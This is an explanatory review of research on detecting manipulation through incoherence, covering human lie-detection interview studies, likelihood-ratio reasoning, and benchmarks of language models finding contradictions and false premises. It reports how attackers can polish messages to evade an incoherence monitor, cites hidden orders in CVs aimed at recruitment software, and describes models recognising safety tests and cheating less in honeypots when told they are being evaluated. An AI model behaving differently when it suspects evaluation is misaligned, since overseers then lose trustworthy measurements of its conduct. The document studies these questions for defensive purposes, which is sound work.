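People who check messages at work usually face harder conditions than these volunteers. For example, an accounts clerk might read a long exchange about a late delivery in which the supplier's bank details change near the end. The clerk already has a plausible reading of the exchange, that a supplier wants to be paid. The account number is presented as new information, and nothing in the sentence prompts the clerk to check it against the first invoice. Such changes are also rare. The experiments on length, overall interpretation and frequency each suggest that the clerk will be less likely to notice the conflict, but none of them combined all these conditions, so they don't show how much less likely.

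The detection rates also don't show how useful the clerk's warnings would be. If 10 of 1,000 three-paragraph messages contained a contradiction, and the clerk did as well as Glenberg's students, the clerk would flag about 5 of those 10 and nearly 300 of the others. Someone who expected few contradictions would probably raise fewer false alarms, but Bottoms and colleagues' results suggest they would also catch fewer real errors.

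In these experiments, researchers mostly planted subtle errors in material that volunteers read with nothing at stake, so the results do not show that a restaurant worker would overlook a customer's demand for the contents of the cash drawer. Fazio writes that people do not try to answer a question with a blatant error, such as one about Nixon taking animals on the ark. The demand for the cash drawer is more like the Nixon question than the Moses question, because it has so little in common with an ordinary order.

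The comparison is only an analogy, because the readers judged facts and consistency, not whether a person had the right to make a request. If the analogy holds, the fake call from head office is closer to the Moses question. Head office does call restaurants and give managers instructions, so the caller has to change only a few details of a familiar routine.

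## When is incoherence evidence of manipulation?

Incoherence is evidence of manipulation only if it is more common among manipulative inputs than among benign ones. Genuine messages are often incoherent. A real supplier may quote the wrong invoice number, and a tired manager may contradict an earlier instruction.

The likelihood ratio expresses how much more common it is:

likelihood ratio = P(incoherent given manipulative) / P(incoherent given benign)

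The likelihood ratio is the share of manipulative inputs that are incoherent divided by the share of benign inputs that are incoherent. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and incoherence is no evidence either way. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the odds that an incoherent input is manipulative as the odds for inputs in general multiplied by this ratio.

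Suppose that 1% of messages are manipulative, and that 60% of manipulative messages and 10% of benign ones are incoherent. Of 10,000 messages, a warning triggered by incoherence would flag 60 manipulative ones and 990 benign ones. Incoherence is six times as common in manipulative messages as in benign ones, but an incoherent message has a 5.7% chance of being manipulative.

Suppose the attackers polish their text until only 12% of their manipulative messages are incoherent. The ratio drops to 1.2, and a warning raises the probability of manipulation from 1% to only 1.2%, although neither the monitor nor the benign messages have changed. The chance that a coherent message is manipulative rises from 0.45% to 0.98%, almost the same as for an unchecked message. Bond and DePaulo's judges, who flagged 47% of lies and 39% of truths, also had a ratio of 1.2.

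These figures assume a monitor who notices every incoherence and never reports one that isn't there. A monitor who did no better than Glenberg's students with three-paragraph texts would flag 42% of the unpolished manipulative messages and 32% of the benign ones, so a flag would raise the estimated probability of manipulation only from 1% to 1.3%. The cue would lose most of its value even if no attacker tried to hide the incoherence.

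How often a misfit appears in benign messages matters as much as how often it appears in manipulative ones. If the monitor looked for a misfit that appeared in 5% of benign messages instead of 10%, and still in 60% of manipulative ones, a flagged message would have a 10.8% chance of being manipulative. Designers can therefore improve a monitor by having it look for misfits that honest people rarely produce, even without any control over how attackers write.

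### Do liars contradict themselves?

Many people assume that a changing story is a sign of lying. *The devil is in the detail*, by Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, cites a survey in which 82% of police officers believed that successive truthful statements are more consistent than successive deceptive ones. Psychologists call this belief the consistency heuristic.

The 2003 review of cues to deception by DePaulo and colleagues is weaker evidence that incoherence signals deception than it first appears. Levine counts a "discrepant" manner among the review's five most diagnostic cues, but Masip and Herrero point out in *New Approaches in Deception Detection II* that this category includes mismatches between channels of communication, such as a speaker's words and expression, as well as contradictory statements. The evidence for cues in general may also be weaker than the review suggests. *The Science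 of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations by Timothy Luke, who found that a slight bias towards publishing positive results could have produced the whole body of evidence even if people could not use cues to spot lies at all.

Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed in 1999 that liars and honest people prepare for a second interview differently. On their "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, liars want to be consistent, so they recall what they said last time and repeat it. Honest people try to remember the event itself again, so they add new details (reminiscences) and leave out some old ones (omissions). Both make an account look less consistent. Contradictions, in which someone reports the same detail differently, are rare in experiments.

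Hudson and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 160 people. The 87 truth-tellers watched a six-and-a-half-minute nature documentary. The 73 liars stole a USB stick and claimed to have been watching the documentary, using a one-page synopsis they had been given. Everyone described the film to an interviewer, then described it again three minutes later. Truth-tellers added more new details the second time, but the two groups did not differ in what they repeated or left out, so the liars were slightly more consistent overall. Changing the interviewer or asking for the events in reverse order did little to make liars less consistent.

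If "inconsistent" means any change between two accounts, the likelihood ratio from these results is at or slightly below 1. There were too few flat contradictions to analyse, so the results don't show how useful one would be to an interviewer. The liars also had an easy task, since they could remember a written summary for a few minutes. But *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier research on repeated interviews also found liars no less consistent than truth-tellers.

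Hudson and colleagues cite memory studies in which witnesses' accounts gained and lost details without becoming less accurate overall. This matters wherever an official compares two accounts from the same person. For example, an asylum officer who counts every added or missing detail against an applicant will often be penalising the ordinary effects of remembering. The officer would wrongly suspect honest applicants and might believe one who had memorised a false story.

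Some irregularities count in a speaker's favour. Psychologists who use Criteria-Based Content Analysis to assess statements in alleged sexual abuse cases treat unprompted corrections, admitted gaps in memory and a jumbled order of events as signs of truth. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, explain that liars tend to avoid corrections because they think corrections sound suspicious. But truthful and deceptive adults differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations on the criteria that liars are thought to avoid for this reason.

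An interviewer can make consistency more informative by asking questions that liars haven't prepared for. In a 2009 experiment that Masip and Herrero describe, 20 pairs had lunch together, while another 20 committed a mock theft and claimed they had been at lunch. Interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Guilty and innocent partners agreed equally well on questions they could anticipate, but guilty partners agreed less than innocent ones when asked to draw the restaurant. A statistical analysis of the drawings correctly classified 80% of the innocent and 75% of the guilty, a likelihood ratio of 3.75. The same analysis of answers about the order and timing of events gave a ratio of only about 1.4.

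Time pressure can also make inconsistency a more useful sign of lying. Walczyk and colleagues (2012) asked 145 people a rapid series of related questions, worded so that the subject was unclear until the last few words. Liars gave more inconsistent answers. Someone writing a scam email isn't under this pressure, and can choose which questions to answer and reread the text before sending it.

### When agreement supports a story

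Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson interrogated ten honest pairs and ten pairs who had invented an alibi, questioning each person twice. The lying partners agreed with each other more than the honest partners did, even though two people who tell the same story usually seem more believable than one. The liars had settled on a story together, while the honest partners had each remembered the event for themselves.

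Philosophers have studied the same problem as a question about coherence and truth. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, their agreement can make the story highly probable, because they would be very unlikely to agree if it were false. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) and *Against Coherence* (Erik Olsson, 2005) use probability theory to examine when this reasoning works. Agreement supports the reports only if each has some credibility of its own and they are at least partly independent.

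An example shows why it needs both conditions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee took some money, and each witness is twice as likely to name the employee if they took it as if they didn't. One report raises the probability to 18%. If a second witness independently names the employee, the two ratios multiply to 4 and the probability rises to 31%. Four independent witnesses raise it to 64%. Independence here means that if we already knew whether the employee took the money, one witness's report wouldn't help us predict another's.

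If the second witness copies the first, the probability stays at 18%, however closely the reports match. A witness who saw something but also talked to the others adds some support, though less than one who had not talked to them. Credibility matters as much as independence. A witness who is equally likely to name the employee whether or not the accusation is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding any number of such witnesses leaves the probability unchanged.

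Even when both conditions hold, more coherent reports are not always more likely to be true. Olsson and, separately, Bovens and Hartmann proved that no general measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, other things being equal.

The author of a manipulative message usually controls everything in it. An email about an unpaid invoice, the attached invoice and the linked website may agree perfectly because one person made all three, so a reader who counts them as three independent sources is mistaken. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, a visitor who looked around the fake business for confirmation would find only what the swindlers had put there. To test such a story, the reader needs information that its author does not control.

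### Holding back the evidence

Police interviewers sometimes have such information. Masip and Herrero note that some police manuals advise revealing it at once, to frighten the suspect into confessing. But a guilty suspect can then invent an innocent explanation that fits. A suspect who is told that the police found fingerprints in a murder victim's flat may say that the victim was a friend. A suspect who does not know about the fingerprints may deny ever having been there.

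Strategic Use of Evidence, an interview method developed in Sweden by Granhag, Strömwall and Maria Hartwig, takes advantage of this. The interviewer first looks for evidence that the suspect is unlikely to know the police have. Without mentioning it, the interviewer asks for a free account of where the suspect was and what happened, then asks specific questions, some about matters the evidence covers. The interviewer then repeats the account so that the suspect can correct any misunderstanding and is committed to the rest. The interviewer waits until after this to compare the account with the evidence and ask the suspect to explain any conflict.

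The method depends on guilty and innocent suspects using different strategies. Guilty suspects tend to leave out incriminating facts and deny them when asked. Innocent suspects tend to expect the truth to come out, so they volunteer facts that look bad for them. A man who visited the flat for innocent reasons will probably mention the visit.

Interviewers can also reveal the evidence in stages. Vrij and colleagues give the example of a suspect who collected a package from a deposit box at a railway station. The interviewer first says that the police have information about a recent visit to the station, and ends with security camera footage showing the box, the date and the time. A liar may at first admit to the visit but not the package, then change the story as the evidence becomes more specific. These changes make the liar's account contradict itself as well as the evidence. Polman, Luther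 and colleagues, in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, likewise report that earlier research found more of both kinds of inconsistency when interviewers disclosed evidence late.

Two experiments by Hartwig and colleagues, described by Masip and Herrero, show how much timing and training can matter. In the first, 116 observers watched interviews with people who had or had not committed a mock crime. Their judgments were correct 43% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start and 62% when the interviewer kept it until the end. In the second, 41 police recruits trained in the technique reached the 85% accuracy mentioned earlier, on both truths and lies, against 56% for 41 untrained recruits. The trained recruits' judgments had a likelihood ratio of 5.7, against about 1.3 for the untrained recruits. Guilty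 suspects contradicted the evidence more when trained recruits interviewed them, and only the trained recruits showed a significant tendency to treat such contradictions as signs of lying.

Half of those suspects were guilty. If only 1% had been guilty and the recruits had judged equally well, a trained recruit's accusation would have been right about 5% of the time.

Hartwig and colleagues (2014) pooled eight studies and found that guilty and innocent suspects differed by 1.06 standard deviations (95% CI 0.70 to 1.43) in how well their statements matched the evidence. Oleszkiewicz and Watson's 2021 update, *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early. Brennen and Magnussen list an effect of 1.72 from this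 update without saying which comparison it measures. Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some effects, because small studies may have inflated them.

Psychologists would call even 1.06 a large effect, but two groups can differ this much on average and still overlap substantially. Brennen and Magnussen show this using Criteria-Based Content Analysis, for which one meta-analysis found an effect of 1.01. Assessors who set the threshold to catch 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, while those who set it to reject only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

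Brennen and Magnussen still consider Strategic Use of Evidence by far the most promising method that relies on human judgment. Instead of a score, it gives the interviewer a specific conflict to investigate, such as a suspect's fingerprint in a place the suspect denies visiting. But innocent suspects contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen recommend treating a conflict as a reason to follow up, not as proof of guilt.

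The evidence may also be wrong. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* notes that the models behind strategic disclosure assume the interviewer's information is accurate, which experimenters can guarantee but police officers cannot. Guilty suspects also seem to learn during the interview. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, suspects contradicted the evidence less often after the interviewer confronted them with earlier contradictions, possibly because they suspected the interviewer knew more.

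A restaurant employee could use the same idea on a suspicious caller. The employee in Salina questioned the man who wanted Bitcoin, but apparently had nothing to check his answers against. Asking him to name the restaurant's area manager, without offering the name first, would at least have tested him on something the employee knew and he might not. A well-prepared caller could still pass. These experiments also involved mock suspects in interview rooms, so they cannot show how often the question would work over the phone.

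### Which kind of misfit is most informative?

Of the three kinds of incoherence, a conflict with outside facts has the best evidence behind it. Vrij and colleagues compared interview methods and found that the methods' effects appeared to grow with the amount of independent evidence available. The effect was 1.06 for Strategic Use of Evidence and 0.42 for methods that judge only the quality of a statement. They also suggest that experimental design could explain the gap, because researchers design the experiments on Strategic Use of Evidence around evidence that suits the method, while the other methods often have to work with whatever stories people tell.

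The likelihood ratio is another reason to expect conflicts with outside facts to be stronger evidence of manipulation than internal contradictions. An attacker can find an internal contradiction by rereading the message, or having a language model reread it, and can remove it without giving up anything. Honest writers have less reason to bother, so polishing makes contradictions rarer in manipulative messages without changing their rate in benign ones. But an attacker has to know the outside facts to avoid conflicting with them. Anyone can look up a company's address, but few outsiders know what it ordered last week or which account it last paid.

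Some conflicts with a record are stronger evidence of manipulation than others. Real suppliers change banks, so a new account number is weak evidence of fraud by itself. The accounts clerk learns much more by calling the supplier on a number from an old invoice, because a genuine supplier will almost always confirm the change and an impostor can't control who answers. If the clerk calls the number in the email instead, the impostor can confirm the change.

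Mismatch with the task can be just as informative when the attack depends on it. Honest job applicants hardly ever put orders to recruitment software in their CVs. An applicant who hides such an order can reword it, but removing it would mean abandoning the attack. None of the interview studies measured this kind of mismatch. The argument also assumes that the monitor knows the task from a source the attacker cannot edit, such as the user's instructions, and it fails when the attacker wants something the recipient does every day. An email asking for a travel refund matches the assistant's duties whether it is honest or not, so checking it against those duties gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

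## Can language models find contradictions, false premises and staged situations?

The oldest way to find contradictions with a program is to give it two sentences and have it judge whether both can be true. Researchers call this task natural language inference, and small specialised models do it quickly. But someone has to choose which sentences to compare, and 1,755 workplace rules form about 1.5 million pairs. A large language model can instead read a whole document and report contradictions, although it may not compare every sentence with every other. Newer systems use a lightweight search to select pairs that might conflict, then a stronger model to judge each pair.

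ContraDoc (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2024) tests whether models can find contradictions in whole documents. It has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and other models of the time did only slightly better than guessing, and that trained annotators also missed many of the contradictions.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, gave the same documents to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they asked only whether a document contradicted itself, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the inconsistent documents and 40% of the consistent ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.9, little better than the 1.7 of Glenberg's students, although the students read much shorter texts of three paragraphs and had to identify the conflicting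 sentences to get credit.

GPT-4o often flagged a document without finding what was wrong with it. It quoted the planted sentence as evidence in only 70% of the inconsistent documents it flagged, or 54% of all the inconsistent documents. Tan and colleagues deleted the sentences it had quoted and asked again until it found nothing more, then had it review the collected list. This raised the 54% to 57%. It did not reduce false alarms, because the model's first answer still decided whether to flag the document.

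Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its answer unless it was very confident helped more. Its detection rate fell to 67%, but its false-positive rate fell to 14%, which raised the likelihood ratio to 4.7. The same instruction made a weaker model, LLaMA 3.2 90B, flag fewer documents without making it better at telling them apart. Its detection rate fell from 62% to 27% and its false-positive rate from 25% to 12%, which left the ratio slightly lower than before.

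### Contradictions between documents

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and read them before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents may disagree, by accident or because someone planted one of them. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) tested whether models can detect these disagreements. They assembled 1,867 sets of documents and used Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write contradictions into 1,167 of them.

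Claude 3 Sonnet also did best at finding the contradictions. When told to think step by step, it flagged 57% of the contradictory sets, and 95% of its flags were correct. Nearly two thirds of the sets contained a contradiction, so its false-positive rate was about 5%. The high precision depends on that high base rate. If only 1% of the sets had contained a contradiction, about one flag in ten would have been correct.

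Without the step-by-step instruction, Sonnet caught only 30%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's detection rate from 54% to 20%. A result for one model and prompt is therefore weak evidence of how another combination will perform.

Sonnet caught 83% of contradictions between two documents but only about 45% of those within a single document. Most of the models also did better when the contradicted statement was important to its document. Otero and Kintsch described a similar weakness in people.

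Some contradictions appear only when the reader combines three documents. For example, one says that a family always takes a tropical holiday in winter, another says that they ski every winter, and a third says that they take only one holiday a year. Two expert annotators recognised a conflict in 17 of 40 such sets. Gokul and colleagues take this as evidence that the contradictions are subtle, but some sets may not have contained one. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three documents are identical, so they cannot conflict with each other. The annotators also saw only the documents involved, while the models had to search a larger collection, so their scores are not comparable.

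### Choosing pairs and checking their context

In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts in collections of workplace policies. They counted two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action can satisfy both. For example, a leave rule for professors does not conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because nobody has to follow both.

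Their system first adds a sentence to each clause saying what it does and whom it covers. It then converts the clauses into lists of numbers, which are similar for clauses with similar meanings, and finds each clause's closest matches. Contradictory clauses are not always the closest matches, so a language model also writes a clause that would contradict the original, and the system favours matches that resemble it. A small model discards the implausible pairs. A stronger model then judges the remaining pairs, reading each clause with the five before it and the five after it.

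To test the system, Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in a local government's policies and 50 in a university's. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the final judgments as follows:

| Collection | Clauses alone: found | Clauses alone: false alarms | With context: found | With context: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government (100 planted) | 81 | 29 | 76 | 5 |
| University (50 planted) | 43 | 29 | 43 | 6 |

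Context removes false alarms because policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. A model that sees the rule without the exception wrongly concludes that it contradicts a clause elsewhere. The counts somewhat understate the errors because they leave out flags that paired a planted clause with the wrong clause.

Having models read whole documents worked much worse. Two other models, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, found over 90% of the contradictions within single documents this way, but fewer than 14% of their flags were correct, so an employee checking them would have gone through seven or eight false alarms for every real contradiction.

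Conflicts between documents remained hard to detect even for the full system. In the government collection, the models that made the final judgments found 82% to 94% of contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. When GPT-5.1 rejected a real contradiction, it had usually classified the two clauses as governing different situations. Gokul and colleagues found that contradictions between documents were easier to detect than those within one. The results probably differ because their contradictory documents often repeated a sentence with one change, while Sami and colleagues rewrote each planted clause in the vocabulary of its new document. An email whose bank details conflict with last year's invoice would be one of the harder cases, because a monitor has to find the invoice before it can compare the two.

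Giving the model more to read did not always help. On the government collection, GPT-5.1 scored 0.69 with search tools and 0.84 with a fixed amount of context, on a measure that combines detection rate and precision. Sami and colleagues suggest that the tools brought in unrelated material, which the model used to explain the conflict away. The introductory paragraphs in Glenberg's experiment may have hindered students in a similar way.

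### Contradictions that nobody planted

The system also found five real contradictions that staff had left in their organisations' rules. One university regulation allows employees without permanent status to be dismissed with no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation. In 27 volumes of US Department of Defense personnel rules, two of 30 candidates were confirmed as conflicts.

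Language models can also help people search for inconsistencies. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE, a tool that uses a language model to look for facts that conflict with other articles. With it, they found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same amount of time. This result doesn't show whether a model working alone would do better than the editors.

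Semnani and colleagues also estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Most of these contradictions are presumably honest mistakes or out-of-date figures. A monitor that treated every contradiction as a sign of manipulation could therefore raise more false alarms as it got better at finding them.

Few studies compare models directly with people. In Mantravadi and colleagues' study, human reviewers read legal documents written by a language model and detected the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases, but the study does not give a model's detection rate for the same task. A 2024 radiology experiment, described in Cheng, Wen and Lu's *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), offers a closer comparison. Researchers planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports, and GPT-4 caught them about as well as radiologists did.

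A chest X-ray report can leave out fluid around the lungs without contradicting itself, so finding the error requires information from the image. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave a small language model both the report and an image classifier's scores for nine conditions. To make sure that the model used both, they paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores. Every report and every set of scores appeared once in a match and once in a mismatch, so a program that ignored either one could be right only half the time.

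After training on 1,816 examples, the model judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly. Without that training it scored near 50%, while keyword rules reached 80.5%. The answer key came from automatic labels and cut-off scores, so the result shows that the model could compare two sources but doesn't show that it could diagnose patients.

### People and models judge the same arguments

The most direct comparison between people and recent models concerns bad reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 adults in the United States each used a five-point scale to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional or predicting disaster from one small step. Participants had read a short introduction to fallacies, so they knew what to look for.

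The researchers told different groups that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the source. All the comments came from people working with AI assistance. Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments under the same labels.

| Judge | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
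|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is people's average rating of sound comments across all labels, because those ratings hardly varied with the label. Their ratings of fallacious comments varied a great deal, and people found a fallacious comment much more logical when it was labelled as human work than when it had no label. People who saw that label or "human with AI assistance" also spent less time on the task. The models' ratings barely changed with the label.

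Although the models resisted a misleading label, they were not better judges overall. People who saw no label rated sound and fallacious comments at least as far apart as any of the models did. The study collected ratings rather than right and wrong answers, so it cannot show what share of the fallacies people or models detected. A wider gap between average ratings may partly reflect greater use of the ends of the scale. The models were more confident than the people, even about fallacious comments.

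People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false choices between two options, while models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Because people and models made different mistakes, Nahar and colleagues suggest using models to check human judgments.

Ignoring the source was right in this experiment because the source label had no bearing on a comment's logic. But an email assistant should not ignore the source when it has to decide whether a payslip request came from the employee or a supplier.

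### Questions that should not have an answer

Peter Gostev created BullshitBench to test whether models object to questions that rest on a false or meaningless premise. Its second version has 100 questions. Steel.dev lists 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one that asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoice templates and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

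Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time, according to Arena. Models have improved quickly but unevenly on this test. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted at least half of the nonsense until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began pushing back on more than 70% of it. In May 2026, the benchmark's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, listed GPT-5.5 chat with clear pushback on 34 of the 100 questions and a partial challenge on 39, so it accepted the other 27.

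These scores depend on how a model responds to a problem as well as whether it notices one. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an analysis of 8,000 answers, argues that the benchmark heavily rewards models for clearly refusing to engage. A model that pointed out the false premise and then tried to guess what the user meant might get only partial credit. All 100 questions are nonsensical, so a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score.

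*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) includes the missing control. It tested a small model that runs on the user's own device on 150 answerable questions as well as 110 based on false premises. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions and wrongly refused 0.7% of the others. A refusal from this model is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the question, but most of the false-premise questions did not produce one. Other small models made up far fewer answers to the same false-premise questions, about 26% for Gemma and about 13% for Llama.

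Ideally, some control questions would sound odd but make sense. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes strange sentences that make sense in a suitable context from nonsense such as "settling dog transparent". A model that objected to both would be reacting to unusual wording, and would probably also object to many harmless requests.

Steel.dev lists no human score for BullshitBench. The closest human figures come from research on the Moses illusion, where people with unlimited time rejected only about a third of the distorted questions. Those were general knowledge questions with a single wrong detail, while many of BullshitBench's questions require specialist knowledge to recognize as flawed, so the two sets of results cannot show whether models or people are better at detecting false premises.

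### Recognising a test

Developers test models in invented situations, for instance by giving a model access to a fictional company's email and watching whether it misuses what it finds. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might recognise a test by checking whether the whole situation is coherent, for example by noticing that the files all date from the same minute or that a secret password is too easy to find. But it might also recognise a test because it resembles others in its training data, so evaluation awareness is not always a response to incoherence.

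In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models and people which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92, so people did better, at least compared with the models available in 2025.

Models have since become much more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no evaluation awareness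 to nearly the American level within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

The 96% is a detection rate with no matching false-positive rate, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 is better than people at telling tests from real use. The likelihood ratio would be 1 if the model had the same thought in 96% of ordinary sessions, and 9.6 if it had the thought in 10% of them. Considering that something might be a test is also a much lower bar than concluding that it is one. Needham and colleagues' scores are more informative on this point because their material included real use.

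For its own audits, Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts transcripts where the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 did this in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models ranged from 32% to 36%. These transcripts all came from audits, so they don't provide a false-positive rate either.

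A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a staged task that offers an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, but rarely in other honeypots. This might mean that it recognised those honeypots as staged, though peralice calls the work very tentative.

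OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result across six models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. The agents did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions, and the models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. Like Baker and Anderson's students, who slowed down at an inconsistency but could not always identify the sentence at fault, these agents could tell that something was unusual and still be wrong about what it was.

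## Are language models better than people at judging honesty?

A program can find a contradiction by comparing two passages. To judge honesty, it has to work out whether the writer believes the words, and a careful liar may not contradict themselves. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) tested whether the models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could judge honesty better than people. People and models made nearly 1,000 judgments in response to several differently worded prompts. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of the statements true. The models judged 67% to 99% true, depending on the prompt.

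*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reprints the figures behind that range. When asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, the models recognised almost every truth but only 1% of the lies. When also told that half the statements were lies, they recognised 78% of the truths and 45% of the lies, and their overall accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, which is higher than people's accuracy in the same study. But an email assistant does not normally have information about what share of the messages it reads are lies.

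Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless the prompt asked about it. Truth-default theory describes people in a similar way. This matters for an assistant that summarises or answers messages, because users don't usually ask it whether the sender is lying. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the later experiments in this section don't show whether newer models behave the same way, because they all asked the models directly about honesty.

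### Models that rarely accuse anyone

Barkett and colleagues tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people paid to invent a stay. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments. Some of the models were reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The main comparison used three pairs of models, with both models in a pair coming from the same company. On average, the reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews true, and the others judged 71% true.

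The paper concludes that reasoning models are less truth-biased than other models but more truth-biased than people. The comparison with people is doubtful, because the reasoning models' 59% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found in people and only slightly above the 56% in Bond and DePaulo's review. DeepSeek is an exception to the comparison between models, since its reasoning model, R1, judged more reviews true than its ordinary model, V3, under all three prompts.

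Accuracy on truths and on lies, taken separately, gives a better idea of how the models judged. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict, calculated from the other two:

| Model and prompt | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, average of three prompts | 98% | 16% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral prompt | 92% | 33% | 4.1 |
| o3, neutral prompt | 75% | 59% | 2.4 |
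| o3, prompt mentioning deception | 74% | 75% | 2.9 |

Barkett and colleagues regard results like GPT-4.1's as sycophantic, meaning that the model affirms what it reads instead of evaluating it critically. But sycophancy usually means agreeing too much with a user, and no user in this experiment had given an opinion of the reviews. The figures don't show why GPT-4.1 seldom called a review fake.

A model that seldom flags reviews as fake can still be useful. If 100 of 1,000 reviews were fake and these rates held, GPT-4.1 would flag 16 fake reviews and 18 genuine ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. With the prompt that mentioned deception, o3 would flag 75 fake reviews and 234 genuine ones. GPT-4.1's ratio of 8.2 is uncertain because it produced only about six false positives in the whole experiment.

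Changing only the prompt's wording could reverse a model's bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5% of the reviews true under the neutral prompt but only 29% when the prompt said the text might be deceptive, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. Warnings also make people more suspicious but no more accurate.

### A model that suspected almost everyone

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) found an even stronger lie bias, a tendency to judge messages false more often than they are. Its 12 studies used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. The model did best when people described their feelings about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of the statements true.

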